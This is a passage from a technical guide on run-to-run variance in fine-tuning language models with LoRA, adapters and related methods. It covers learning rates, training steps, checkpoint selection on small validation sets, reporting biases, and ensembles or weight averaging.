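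Zhang and colleagues list an early paper on adapters, by Houlsby and colleagues (2019), among those that used the uncorrected version of Adam. That flaw may have caused some of the unstable training in the paper.

### Too few steps

Both papers also found that the usual three epochs were too short for small datasets. Mosbach and colleagues cut CoLA, MRPC and QNLI to 1,000 training examples each. Three epochs on these samples led to many more failed runs than three epochs on the full datasets. When they trained on the samples for as many steps as on the full data, only one run failed on CoLA and none on the other two, though average scores were still lower than with the full data.

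Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with the corrected optimiser. Three epochs on 1,000 examples took 96 steps, and they searched for a better length between 200 and 3,200 steps. The table shows means and standard deviations over 20 seeds.

| Task, 1,000 examples | 96 steps | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 52.2 ± 4.2 | 67.5 ± 1.1 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 74.0 ± 2.7 | 77.4 ± 0.8 |
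| QNLI | 78.6 ± 2.0 | 81.4 ± 0.9 |
| MRPC | 80.5 ± 3.3 | 83.8 ± 2.1 |
| CoLA | 45.9 ± 1.6 | 48.8 ± 1.4 |

The fall in deviation is clearly larger than chance on the first three tasks, borderline on MRPC and negligible on CoLA. On the full CoLA dataset, longer training changed the score from 63.0 ± 1.5 to 62.4 ± 1.7, so extra steps do not always help.

The recipe that Mosbach and colleagues recommended combines the two remedies: Adam with bias correction, a peak learning rate of 0.00002 and 20 epochs. On CoLA, where a model that always gives the same label scores zero, it raised the mean score from the default recipe's 45.6 ± 25.6 to 62.1 ± 1.8. Six failed runs scoring zero and 19 runs scoring 60 would produce almost exactly the default recipe's mean and standard deviation. On RTE, the mean score rose from 50.9 ± 4.5 to 67.3 ± 2.7. The stabilising method Mixout had a larger standard deviation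 on RTE (7.9) than the default recipe, but only because most default runs had failed and so had similar scores.

Such stabilising methods also helped less when optimisation improved, so a method can look impressive simply because the baseline was badly trained. When Zhang and colleagues tested Mixout with the corrected optimiser, it scored 90.4 ± 1.4 on MRPC, against 90.8 ± 1.3 for ordinary fine-tuning.

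### What carries over when most weights are frozen

The missing correction probably explains few recent failures with LoRA. *One Rate Is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AdamW, a common version of Adam, as the standard optimiser for LoRA, with the correction included. Hugging Face made the corrected version the default in its library in July 2019. Old scripts and custom optimisers may still lack the correction, so they are worth checking.

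The vanishing-gradient findings are harder to apply to parameter-efficient tuning, because both 2020 papers tested only full fine-tuning, in which a run can overwrite the top layers. Runs with LoRA or adapters also collapse, even though the pretrained weights stay intact, so damage to those weights can't be necessary for collapse. The added parts can still distort the vectors that pass through the top layers, and a new classification head still starts at random. It is therefore plausible that the lower layers of a failed LoRA run receive almost no gradient. Recording the gradient norm of B in each layer would test this. The gradient norm of A is less useful at the start, because when B starts at zero, A's gradient is zero at the first step even in healthy runs.

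Zhang and colleagues gave BERT's top layers new random weights before training, which raised the RTE score from 69.5 ± 2.5 to 72.6 ± 1.6. This remedy doesn't carry over to parameter-efficient tuning that freezes those layers, because they would stay random.

Chen and colleagues tested the advice about training length on parameter-efficient methods, and their results support it. The evidence on learning rates comes first because the learning rate affects how many steps a run needs.

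### Learning rate and size together

A learning rate that works well for a small LoRA can make training collapse for a large one. *Parameter Efficient Instruction Tuning* (He, 2024) tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 to follow written instructions, using 707 tasks with 100 examples each, and tested it on 119 other tasks. The table shows ROUGE scores at three learning rates for LoRA and adapters of the same nominal sizes.

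| Rank or width | LoRA, 0.0001 | LoRA, 0.0005 | LoRA, 0.001 | Adapter, 0.0001 | Adapter, 0.0005 | Adapter, 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43.0 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 44.9 |
| 32 | 43.6 | 45.5 | 42.2 | 44.2 | 46.0 | 43.2 |
| 64 | 44.2 | 44.4 | 27.8 | 45.2 | 20.7 | 5.3 |
| 128 | 45.5 | 35.1 | 33.3 | 46.0 | 5.8 | 41.4 |
| 256 | 46.5 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 46.4 | 42.7 | 4.3 |
| 512 | 47.1 | 23.2 | 0.0 | 46.7 | 5.0 | 4.3 |

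A larger LoRA is always better at a learning rate of 0.0001, but at 0.001 the smallest is best and the two largest score zero. An experimenter who tried only one of these rates could conclude that higher rank helps or that it hurts, depending on the rate. This may be one reason why studies of size disagree, and it is a good reason to distrust any comparison of sizes at a single learning rate.

Some of the scores in between are probably averages of working and failed runs. He reports that unstable runs produced empty text, which scored close to zero and pulled the averages down. If each entry is the mean of three seeds, as in the study's plot of LoRA and adapter sizes, the 27.8 at rank 64 could come from one empty run and two runs at 41.7, which is about the score at rank 32.

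The adapters fail less predictably. At a learning rate of 0.0005, widths 64, 128 and 512 do badly, but width 256 scores 42.7. Width 128 scores 5.8 at that rate but 41.4 at 0.001. No single threshold fits these results. With so few runs per entry, which combinations of width and rate trained successfully probably depended on the seed, so one good run at a high rate is weak evidence that the rate is safe.

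A learning rate that is too low can also produce a very low score. In the same study, BitFit scored 1.3 at 0.00001, rose to 41.5 at 0.0005 and dropped to 20.8 at 0.001. Changing the method can shift the usable range of rates. In prefix tuning at 0.00005, the plain prefix scored lower than the version with a generating network in all 15 comparisons across prefix lengths and network widths, but at 0.001 it scored higher in 14 of the 15. He concludes that the network makes training more stable, but this holds only at the lower rates.

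The experiment used about 70,000 training examples, so it was not few-shot. LoRA was also less stable in this study when trained on fewer tasks, so a high learning rate is unlikely to be safer when data is scarce.

### How the LoRA scaling changes the effective rate

The learning rate of a LoRA run is hard to interpret without knowing the scaling factor s in W + sBA, which is usually α/r. Some people keep α fixed when they change the rank r, so s shrinks as r grows, while others set α to a fixed multiple of r, which keeps s constant. Alderete and colleagues used s = α/√r, which Kalajdzievski proposed in 2023 to keep gradients from shrinking at high ranks.

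A single training example shows how much this matters. Let u = Ax be the vector of r numbers passed to B, and let B start at zero.

1. In plain gradient descent, the gradient for B is sguᵀ, so the first step changes the layer's output by −ηs²‖u‖²g. The squared length ‖u‖² is a sum of r terms and grows in proportion to r.
2. Adam moves every entry of B by η, with the signs that reduce the loss. Each output then changes by ηs(|u_1| + … + |u_r|), which is also a sum of r terms but contains s only once.

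The table shows how much larger the first change in the output is at rank 256 than at rank 8, with the same learning rate.

| Scaling | Plain gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| s = α/r, α fixed | 1/32 | 1 |
| s = α/√r, α fixed | 1 | 5.7 |
| s the same at every rank | 32 | 32 |

With Adam and the usual scaling, the first step is the same size at every rank if α is fixed. If α grows with the rank, the same learning rate has 32 times the effect at rank 256. He set α equal to the rank in a separate experiment on Llama 2 but gives no value for the T5 grid. If he used the same rule there, the zeros at high ranks are unsurprising. The calculation covers only the first step on one example, so it can't predict the best rate for a whole run.

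Even within one LoRA module, a single learning rate doesn't suit every part equally. The product BA is a sum of r pieces, each made from one column of B and one row of A. Wang and colleagues tracked these pieces in 224 modules of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 during training on mathematics. In the median module, the fastest piece changed twice as fast as the slowest, and in 1% of modules it changed more than eight times as fast. The pieces' order by speed settled within about 1,000 steps and then persisted, and the starting matrices alone did not predict it. Giving each piece its own learning rate, as Wang and colleagues do, improved average scores, but this doesn't establish that results vary less between seeds.

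### A rate can be too high without causing a collapse

The clearest evidence on learning rate and seeds comes from the October 2026 study by Alderete and colleagues. They trained a 400-million-parameter encoder to classify prompts to a chatbot as safe or unsafe, with 15 seeds each for LoRA and full fine-tuning. They first used learning rates based on earlier work, 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

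LoRA scored 82.6 ± 2.0 and full fine-tuning scored 84.6 ± 0.4. Ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst full fine-tuning run. No LoRA run collapsed, since the lowest scored 77.7 and guessing would give 50. A reader could easily have concluded that LoRA is less accurate and less stable on this task.

Alderete and colleagues then tried six rates for each method, with five seeds per rate, and compared them on separate validation data.

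| Rate relative to the first choice | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 86.3 ± 1.0 | 85.9 ± 0.6 |
| 1/4 | 86.9 ± 0.8 | 86.8 ± 0.4 |
| 1/2 | 86.2 ± 0.8 | 86.8 ± 0.4 |
| 1 | 83.6 ± 1.6 | 86.6 ± 0.6 |
| 2.5 | 80.5 ± 1.1 | 84.8 ± 0.7 |
| 5 | 68.0 ± 11.8 | 83.2 ± 1.4 |

For both methods, the best learning rate was a quarter of the one first chosen. At these rates, 15 new runs of each method on the original test data gave 84.4 ± 0.7 for LoRA and 84.1 ± 0.6 for full fine-tuning. All 15 LoRA runs came within one point of full fine-tuning's median. LoRA's standard deviation fell by a factor of three, whereas chance could plausibly explain a factor of only about 1.7 with 15 runs.

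The first learning rate was probably too high for LoRA partly because of the scaling factor. With rank 16 and α = 64, α/√r is 16, four times the usual α/r. LoRA did best at a quarter of its first rate, which by the calculation for Adam exactly offsets the larger factor. This match may be a coincidence, because three neighbouring rates did almost equally well and full fine-tuning, which has no scaling factor, also did best at a quarter of its first rate.

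Small differences in computation may also matter more at the higher rate. When Alderete and colleagues repeated one LoRA run at its first rate with the same seed, 132 of the 1,709 predicted labels changed, whereas a repeat of one full fine-tuning run matched the original exactly. One repeat of each method is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the wider spread between LoRA seeds.

The study used 29,095 training examples, so these rates don't indicate which rates would suit 100 examples. But it shows that a difference in run-to-run spread between two methods can disappear once both have suitable learning rates. Many comparisons in earlier sections used a single rate or searched only a few, so some of the differences they found might also disappear.

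### Counting steps instead of epochs

Researchers often train for the same number of epochs on every dataset, so small datasets get far fewer updates than large ones. With a batch size of 16, CB's 225 training examples give 15 steps per epoch, the last on a single example.

| Training examples | Steps per epoch | 3 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 | 6 | 40 | 100 |
| 225 (CB) | 15 | 45 | 300 | 750 |
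| 360 (COPA) | 23 | 69 | 460 | 1,150 |
| 2,241 (RTE) | 141 | 423 | 2,820 | 7,050 |

Chen and colleagues tested whether the spread depends on the number of examples or the number of training steps. They ran full fine-tuning and four parameter-efficient methods on 1,000 and 2,000 examples from WiC, with 20 seeds each, and plotted the standard deviation against the number of steps. For each parameter-efficient method, the curves for the two data sizes were closely intertwined, so doubling the data made no clear difference to the spread at the same number of steps.

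The spread first rose and then fell as training went on. A simple model shows why. Suppose that a run scores 50 until it learns the task and 65 afterwards, and that different seeds learn it at different steps. When a share p of the runs has learned it, the standard deviation is

15√(p(1 − p)).

The deviation is zero at the start, 7.5 when half the runs have learned the task, 4.5 when nine tenths have, and zero again when all have. Stopping every run after a small, fixed number of epochs may leave the deviation near its peak. Training for longer helps slow runs, but if a tenth of the runs never learn the task, the deviation stays at 4.5 however long training lasts.

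In Chen and colleagues' experiment, prefix tuning took longer than the other methods to get past the rising stage. This suggests that some of its large deviations on small datasets came from runs that stopped too early, but that does not explain its low averages on large datasets.

The LoRA runs of Alderete and colleagues show a similar rise and fall in one setting. When a generative model with 400 million parameters was trained to write the verdict "safe" or "unsafe", the deviation over 15 seeds was 2.1 points after 250 steps, 6.2 after 500, 2.9 after 750 and 2.0 after 1,818. Each run made a single pass through the data, so more steps also meant more examples. With the encoder, LoRA's deviation stayed at about 2 points, perhaps because the learning rate was too high for training to settle.

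A smaller spread does not always mean a better model. Chen and colleagues warn that longer training on a small dataset may not improve the score, and that the best checkpoint may come while the spread is still high. When Mosbach and colleagues fully fine-tuned BERT on RTE, however, validation accuracy did not drop even when the training loss reached 0.00001. With a few hundred examples, it is safer to train for long enough and save checkpoints along the way than to assume the last one is the best. The next section covers how to choose among them.

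### An order of settings to try

The steps below put checks that need little compute before searches that need a lot. Their order is based on the experiments above and some judgement, since none of those experiments tested the whole sequence on scarce data.

1. Check the run itself. Confirm that the new parameters and the whole classification head are trainable and that Adam applies its correction. Count the predicted labels, or read some of the generated answers.
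2. Fix the size and the scaling. For LoRA, rank 8 with the software's usual α/r is a reasonable start. Record α along with the learning rate.
3. Set the length in steps. For 225 examples in batches of 16, 20 epochs give 300 steps. With 32 examples, the same number of steps takes 150 epochs. If the training loss is still falling steadily at the end, train for longer. A 10 per cent warm-up is a sensible default, and it has to grow with the total length.
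4. Search the learning rate in factors of two to four, with at least three seeds per rate. For LoRA, 0.0001 is a useful midpoint, but soft prompts may need rates thousands of times higher. Prefer a rate whose neighbours on both sides also work, because the best single score may lie next to a rate at which runs fail.
5. Use the training loss to rule out bad rates when the validation set is tiny. Twenty-five examples can't separate two rates that differ by a point, but a loss stuck near ln K needs no validation data to detect. A stuck or diverging run calls for a lower rate or a longer warm-up before it calls for more steps.
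6. Change the rank or adapter width only after this, and search the rate again for each new size. If a large size works only at one low rate, a smaller one leaves more room for error.
7. If an occasional run still collapses at a rate that otherwise works, train again with another seed and count the failure in the reported results.

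## Selecting a checkpoint and reporting the result

A training run usually saves several checkpoints, and practitioners typically use a validation set to choose which one to keep. When labels are scarce, this set is tiny, so the choice depends partly on luck.

### Noise in a small validation set

Holding back a tenth of CB's training set leaves 25 validation examples, so each one is worth 4 points of accuracy. If a checkpoint's true accuracy is p, its score on n examples has a standard error of

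√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a checkpoint's true accuracy is 80 per cent, its measured accuracy on 25 examples has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/25), or 8 percentage points, so it could easily score 72 or 88 per cent.

Comparing two checkpoints on the same examples cancels some of this noise, but not enough to identify the better one reliably. Suppose one checkpoint is truly 4 points better, and only one of the two is right on a tenth of examples. On 25 examples, the better checkpoint scores higher 62 per cent of the time and lower 16 per cent of the time, and the rest are ties. Someone who breaks ties at random will keep the worse checkpoint 27 per cent of the time.

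Mistakes in choosing a checkpoint add to the spread between runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points between runs and 4 points between checkpoints within a run, choosing checkpoints almost at random gives a total standard deviation of √(5² + 4²) ≈ 6.4 points.

When the validation set is small, the best validation score alone may also not reveal that a model has learned nothing. A model that guesses on COPA's 40 validation examples scores 50 per cent on average, with a standard error of 7.9 points. If its guesses at each checkpoint were independent, the best of 20 checkpoints would score about 65 per cent, close to LoRA's average test score of 66 per cent on COPA. The effect is smaller in practice because real checkpoints resemble one another.

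### Choosing checkpoints on the test data

Because the official test labels are private, many researchers have chosen checkpoints on the same examples they test on. Chen and colleagues measured the effect in their second RTE experiment. They always tested on the same half of the official validation set, and chose checkpoints on either that half or the other. Training stopped after ten epochs without improvement in loss or in accuracy. The table gives mean accuracy and standard deviation over 20 runs.

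| Method | Loss, other half | Loss, test half | Accuracy, other half | Accuracy, test half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 78.9 ± 1.4 | 78.9 ± 1.4 | 79.3 ± 1.9 | 79.6 ± 2.2 |
| Adapter | 75.1 ± 1.6 | 76.3 ± 4.3 | 76.6 ± 3.6 | 78.4 ± 3.7 |
| Prefix tuning | 57.6 ± 2.7 | 66.2 ± 8.5 | 57.8 ± 4.9 | 67.2 ± 11.4 |
| LoRA | 75.2 ± 2.8 | 75.9 ± 3.4 | 75.1 ± 3.3 | 77.7 ± 4.6 |
| BitFit | 70.8 ± 10.4 | 71.3 ± 10.2 | 66.8 ± 13.0 | 68.2 ± 13.7 |

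With accuracy as the stopping rule, choosing the checkpoint on the test half raised prefix tuning from 57.8 to 67.2 but full fine-tuning only from 79.3 to 79.6. The gain is larger when the score fluctuates during a run, because the highest score on the test half is then partly luck, and choosing that checkpoint inflates the reported result. There is little to gain when neighbouring checkpoints make nearly the same predictions. Liu and colleagues, who developed the T-Few recipe, noticed that prompt tuning's validation score could fluctuate wildly during training.

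BitFit varied most between runs but gained only 1.4 points. This could be because its wide spread came from runs stuck at the majority-class score, since every checkpoint of a stuck run scores the same. The leak therefore favours methods whose scores fluctuate within a run, and these are not always the methods that vary most between runs.

Lucky peaks probably don't account for prefix tuning's whole gain, because they would raise the mean but would not normally more than double the standard deviation. Changing the half also changed when training stopped, so some runs may have trained longer and learned the task. Chen and colleagues used only one split, and a different split might have given a smaller or larger gain.

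According to Chen and colleagues, the prompt-tuning papers by Lester, Vu and their colleagues used the same set to select a checkpoint and to report the result, while the original LoRA and BitFit papers used separate sets. A table that copies scores from all of these papers will therefore tend to favour prompt tuning.

The same bias appears with recent generative models, though it is smaller. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) analysed 75 runs of LoRA and full fine-tuning on models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The checkpoint chosen for its accuracy on one half of the test questions beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other half, so almost all of the apparent gain was luck.

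### Reporting the best of many runs

Reporting only the best run has a similar effect. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of n runs has an expected score of

μ + c_n σ,

where c_n depends only on the number of runs.

| Runs | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c_n | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, prefix tuning scored 57.4 ± 8.0 on RTE. The expected best of 20 runs is 57.4 + 1.87 × 8.0, or about 72. The same calculation gives about 80 for full fine-tuning, which averaged 73.8. Reporting the best run instead of the mean would therefore shrink the gap between the two methods from 16 points to about 7.

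Real scores are not normally distributed, so the formula's predicted best score can be too low or too high. Seventeen prefix-tuning runs at 54 and three at 76 would give almost exactly the reported mean and deviation, but the best score, 76, would be higher than the formula predicts. For BitFit's 70.7 ± 10.8, the formula predicts a best score of 91. If a few failed runs caused the wide spread, as seems likely, the best run probably scored much lower than that. The general pattern still fits Chen and colleagues' plot of best runs, where prefix tuning came close to full fine-tuning on most tasks.

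It is legitimate to train several runs, keep the one with the best validation score and report its test score. That run's validation score overestimates its accuracy. Suppose the true accuracy of runs has a standard deviation of 8 points and validation noise adds another 8. The run with the highest validation score out of five will then score about 13 points above average on validation, but its true accuracy will be only 6.6 points above average.

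Some recent papers still report best results. *MeTA-LoRA* (2025) compares its method with LoRA trained on 50 or 100 examples per task and reports "the best results obtained on the benchmarks" for this baseline. To interpret such a figure, readers need to know how many results it was chosen from and whether the other methods had as many attempts.

### True few-shot learning

A method can keep its test set separate and still use far more labels than its name suggests. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, distinguish three settings:

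- In multi-distribution few-shot learning, researchers choose the settings with labelled data from other tasks.
- In tuned few-shot learning, they train on a few examples but choose the settings with a large validation set from the same task.
- In true few-shot learning, they have only the few labelled examples, for training and for every choice.

The validation set can be much larger than the training set, and a method's gains can depend on its size. *LAMP* (2026) adapts image models using four labelled images per class. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, that makes 40 training images, but the full validation set has 5,400. With the full validation set, the method beat its baseline by 5.3 and 6.7 points on two models. With one validation image per class, the selection procedure fell back on the baseline in 19 of 20 cases.

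Perez and colleagues tested whether the few examples are enough to choose good settings. They used ADAPET, a method that fully fine-tunes a large version of ALBERT, with 32 labelled examples from each SuperGLUE task. There were 16 combinations of two settings, the stopping point and the share of words hidden in an additional training exercise. They compared two ways of choosing:

- Cross-validation divides the examples into equal parts, holds out each part in turn and trains on the others.
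- Minimum description length tests each part after training only on the parts before it, so it favours settings that learn quickly from little data.

| How the settings were chosen | Average SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|
| Worst on the evaluation data | 69.4 |
| Average over all 16 | 73.9 |
| Minimum description length | 73.4 |
| Cross-validation | 73.0 |
| Best on the evaluation data | 77.2 |

Neither method did better than a random choice would on average. The 77.2 overstates what better selection could achieve, because Perez and colleagues chose those settings on the evaluation data, so the score includes some luck. ADAPET's published score was 77.3, ahead of two earlier methods at 74.1 and 76.8, but without the large validation set it scored below both.

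Choosing the wording of prompts was also difficult. With five examples and no training, prompts chosen by either method beat the average prompt but closed only 20 to 40 per cent of the gap between it and the best one. Using up to 40 examples brought no consistent improvement.

### Cross-validation or repeated random splits

In *FewNLU*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021) are more optimistic about selection. They had 64 labelled examples per task and searched over the learning rate, the prompt and the training length, among other settings. They prefer to split the examples at random into equal halves for training and validation, do this four times and average the validation scores. This tests each setting on 4 × 32 = 128 predictions, compared with 64 in four-fold cross-validation.

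The repeated splits ranked settings much more reliably than cross-validation, with an average rank correlation between validation and test scores of 0.72 against 0.44. Yet the settings they chose scored 79.0 on the test data, hardly better than the 78.7 for those chosen by cross-validation. Both methods may be good enough to avoid bad settings but not to pick the best of several good ones.

The two studies may disagree partly because they searched different settings. A bad learning rate can ruin a run, so even a few examples can reveal it. ADAPET's search over 16 combinations did not include the learning rate.

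With extremely little data, cross-validation tunes settings for a smaller training set than the final model will use. Five-fold cross-validation on five examples per class trains on only four per class, and one example per class leaves nothing to split. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on its image benchmark, five-fold cross-validation chose worse settings than the ones that worked best on average for the dataset, especially with few examples.

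### A fixed recipe from other tasks

The T-Few recipe avoids selection by training for 1,000 steps in batches of eight at a learning rate of 0.003 and keeping the last checkpoint. It scored 75.8 per cent on RAFT, against 73.5 for the human baseline, and 72.4 per cent on nine other datasets. The RAFT score is better evidence for the recipe because RAFT has no validation set, whereas Liu and colleagues had used the other nine datasets to design it.

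*SD-LoRA* (2026) follows a similar practice for models that combine images and text. It chooses one configuration using validation data from six datasets and applies it unchanged to 11 datasets. For any dataset in both groups, the result is tuned few-shot learning.

A fixed recipe works only if similar settings suit different tasks. *PLoRA* (2025) tested 120 LoRA configurations and found that the best one depended on both the task and the base model. Luo and colleagues drew ten tasks from EuroSAT, each with one image per class. The best learning rate for the pretrained part of the model ranged from 0.000002 to 0.00005 across these tasks, and the best number of epochs from 15 to 40. Some of this variation is noise, because the best settings for each task were chosen using a single set of images.

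Luo and colleagues avoid selecting a single model by training with several settings and averaging the models' outputs. On EuroSAT, models trained with nine combinations of learning rates scored 60.0 on average and 71.0 at best, while averaging their outputs gave 70.2. The next section covers ensembles of this kind.

Training length may be easier to transfer than other settings. *Practical Fine-Tuning of Autoregressive Models on Limited Handwritten Texts* (2025) adapts a text-recognition model to a new writer from a few transcribed lines. It compares stopping rules including zero error on the training lines, four-fold cross-validation and a fixed number of epochs estimated from 26 other writers. The fixed number of epochs was preferable with the smallest amounts of data.

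### Loss, accuracy or the last checkpoint

When Chen and colleagues kept validation and test data separate in their RTE experiment, stopping on the loss gave a smaller standard deviation than stopping on accuracy for all five methods. Neither rule gave consistently better average scores. One likely reason for the smaller deviation is that accuracy on a small validation set moves in large steps. It can stay flat for ten epochs while the model is still improving, so stopping on accuracy can end training too early.

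Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, found a similar problem with tabular and image data. After a full run, choosing a checkpoint by the target metric, such as accuracy, often worked as well as choosing by loss, or better. It could do worse if the same metric also determined when to stop training. Finishing the planned run before choosing a checkpoint is therefore safer where computing time allows.

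On a small validation set, a single odd or mislabelled example can change which checkpoint looks best by loss. If the model gives 99 per cent probability to a wrong answer on one of 25 examples, that adds 0.18 to the average loss.

For models that write out their answers, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss can be worse than simply using the last one. In 60 mathematics runs, Chang and colleagues found that the lowest-loss checkpoint scored 0.70 points below the last. Loss depends on the probability of every word in the reference solution, whereas the test checks only whether the final answer is right.

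Choosing a checkpoint by the accuracy of its generated answers was better, but it needed enough examples. On average, the chosen checkpoint matched the last one with about 310 examples and scored about 0.3 points lower with 32. On commonsense questions, the gap with 32 examples was about 0.8 points. The last checkpoint is therefore a good default after a normal run, but not after one that diverged near the end.

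### Training on the validation examples

The remaining option is to train on every label. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) either trained directly on a small set of correct labels, with fixed settings for 6,000 steps, or used that set as validation data to guide training on a large set of automatically generated, error-prone labels. On most classification tasks, LoRA, adapters and BitFit did better with direct training once there were 10 to 20 correct labels per class. With fewer than five per class, using them for validation worked better.

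This comparison probably overstates the benefit for someone whose training labels are already correct. The benefit also depends on how many examples are returned relative to the size of the training set. Returning 25 examples to CB's training set enlarges it by 11 per cent, while returning 32 to a set of 32 doubles it. Zheng and colleagues use examples for both validation and training by choosing settings on splits and then retraining on all the examples.

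After retraining on all the labelled examples, there is no validation set left to reveal a collapse, but the training loss and the distribution of predicted labels still can. Data from elsewhere is a weak substitute for a validation set. In *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025), selecting a checkpoint using only retrieved outside images picked the first epoch, and using only training accuracy picked the last.

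With a few dozen labels, the most defensible approach is to take settings and a training length from similar tasks, use any held-out examples only to rule out clear failures, and then retrain on all the labelled examples. With several hundred, repeated training/validation splits can also help choose the learning rate.

### A checklist for judging a published comparison

1. Find out which examples the researchers used to choose the checkpoint and which they used for the final score. If these are the same, distrust gains for methods whose scores fluctuate during training.
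2. Count every label, including those for validation and for designing the prompt. Perez and colleagues recommend including all of them in the stated number of examples.
3. Check whether the score is a mean, a median or a best run, and how many runs it comes from. For a best run, use c_n to estimate how much luck may have added.
4. Check that every method had the same chance to find good settings. In its survey of earlier papers, *Learning Rate Matters* counts a LoRA baseline's learning rate as tuned only if the researchers tried at least three values.
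5. Trace settings borrowed from earlier work. If someone tuned them on the same benchmark, they carry information from its labels.
6. Compare the scores with the majority-class score, and look for failed runs that the researchers left out.
7. Consider the size of the test set. On CB's 56 test examples, a model with 80 per cent accuracy has a standard error of 5.3 points. More seeds do not remove this uncertainty, because every run faces the same 56 examples.
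8. See whether the labelled examples changed between runs or stayed fixed.
9. Look for a list of all the settings tried and the number of evaluations on the test set. Perez and colleagues ask researchers to report both, and ideally to test only once.

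## Reducing the variance with ensembles, averaging, noise and added examples

Runs can differ even with a suitable method, starting point and schedule. The remaining remedies either combine several models or change what a single model is exposed to during training. Some of them reduce the spread of results or improve the average, but not both.

### What averaging predictions can fix

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, usually trained with different seeds. Hard voting picks the label that the most models predict. Soft voting averages the models' probabilities for each label and picks the label with the highest average.

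Take one test text, and let p_m be the probability that run m gives to the right label. It splits into an average over all possible seeds and a deviation for this run:

p_m = p̄ + e_m.

If the deviations from p̄ have a standard deviation of σ, the average over M independent runs varies around p̄ with a standard deviation of σ/√M. Averaging ten runs cuts the standard deviation by a factor of 3.2 but doesn't change p̄. In a two-class task, a large ensemble will nearly always get a text right if p̄ is 0.6 and nearly always get it wrong if p̄ is 0.4. Ensembles therefore make predictions more repeatable but can't correct mistakes that most seeds share.

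Those shared mistakes limit the accuracy an ensemble can reach. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) reports scores for random groups drawn from 261 adapted models that predict brain responses. The gap to the best achievable score shrank with group size n, in proportion to n^(−0.94). By that formula, three models give 64 per cent of the possible gain, five give 78 per cent and ten give 89 per cent. Changing only the seed, the LoRA rank or the training subset added little diversity, while changing the architecture added much more.

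With LoRA, an ensemble takes little extra storage. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, trained five rank-8 adapters for the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. Each adapter takes 30 megabytes, compared with 25 gigabytes for the model. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, two of them with only about 400 training examples, averaging the adapters' probabilities usually improved accuracy considerably. Data order contributed more to the gain than the starting values did, so it makes sense to vary the data order as well as the starting values.

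The averaged probabilities were still badly overconfident on the smallest datasets. On the science and mathematics questions, the ensemble got 41 per cent right, but its average loss was 4.04. Assigning equal probability to each of the four answers would give a loss of 1.39.

More recent work on LoRA ensembles mostly uses far more data. In *EulerLoRA* (2026), an ensemble of 16 adapters scored 95.9 per cent on an image-classification test, and an ensemble of two higher-rank adapters scored 95.4 per cent.

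### Averaging weights

An ensemble of ten LoRA adapters needs ten passes through the model for every text. Averaging the adapters' weights instead gives a single model that runs at normal speed.

Stochastic weight averaging averages the weights from many steps late in a single run. At that stage, the weights tend to move back and forth around a good solution, and their average lies closer to its centre than most single checkpoints do. Averaging doesn't help if the whole run is stuck at a poor solution.

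Averaging LoRA matrices from different runs is riskier, because very different matrices can have the same product. Suppose that A and B are single numbers, both equal to 1 in one run and both equal to −1 in the other. Each run changes the weight by BA = 1, but averaging A and B separately makes both 0, so the averaged matrices don't change the weight.

- Average of the products: (1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1))/2 = 1.
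- Product of the averages: (1 − 1)/2 × (1 − 1)/2 = 0.

Averaging the matrices separately has wiped out a change on which both runs agreed. In general,

((B_1 + B_2)/2)((A_1 + A_2)/2) = (B_1A_1 + B_2A_2)/4 + (B_1A_2 + B_2A_1)/4.

Each run's update gets a weight of 1/4 instead of 1/2, and the last term combines matrices that never trained together. With N runs, the weight drops to 1/N². In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) describe a scaling error in their own merging code whose effect looked like a drawback of merging. Correct scaling doesn't remove the mixed terms, though. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that merging A and B separately typically lowered performance by more than 10 per cent on average compared with merging their products. Both papers merged adapters trained on different material, not adapters from repeated runs of one task.

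The mixed terms do no harm if the runs share the same A. Short few-shot runs that start from one saved A and differ only in data order may end with nearly the same A, because it has little time to change. Otherwise, it is safer to average the products BA and add the result to the frozen weights. The averaged update can have a rank of up to N times r, but this does not affect speed after merging.

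*Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025) reports the most encouraging test of this approach. Eight rank-32 adapters were trained with a little noise in each update, then merged by averaging their matrix products. On eight commonsense tests, the merged Llama 2 scored 82.7, against 78.7 for the best single adapter. For Llama 3, the scores were 87.3 and 85.3. Merging raised the scores, but the comparison doesn't show how much a second merged model would differ from the first.

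### Mixout, noise and paraphrases

Mixout pulls a model back towards its pretrained values. At each training step, it resets every weight w to its original value w_0 with probability p and otherwise uses

w_0 + (w − w_0)/(1 − p).

Dividing by 1 − p keeps the average equal to w. At p = 0.9, Mixout sets nine in ten changes from w_0 to zero for that step and multiplies the rest by ten. Frozen weights already equal w_0, so in parameter-efficient tuning Mixout can affect only the trained parts, many of which are new and have no pretrained value to return to.

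Adding noise to the input embeddings or the weights discourages solutions that work only at one exact point. If the noise δ has variance σ² in each direction, the average loss is approximately

L(x) + (σ²/2) × (sum of the second derivatives of L).

Training with noise therefore penalises sharp curvature. Too much noise hides what the examples have to teach.

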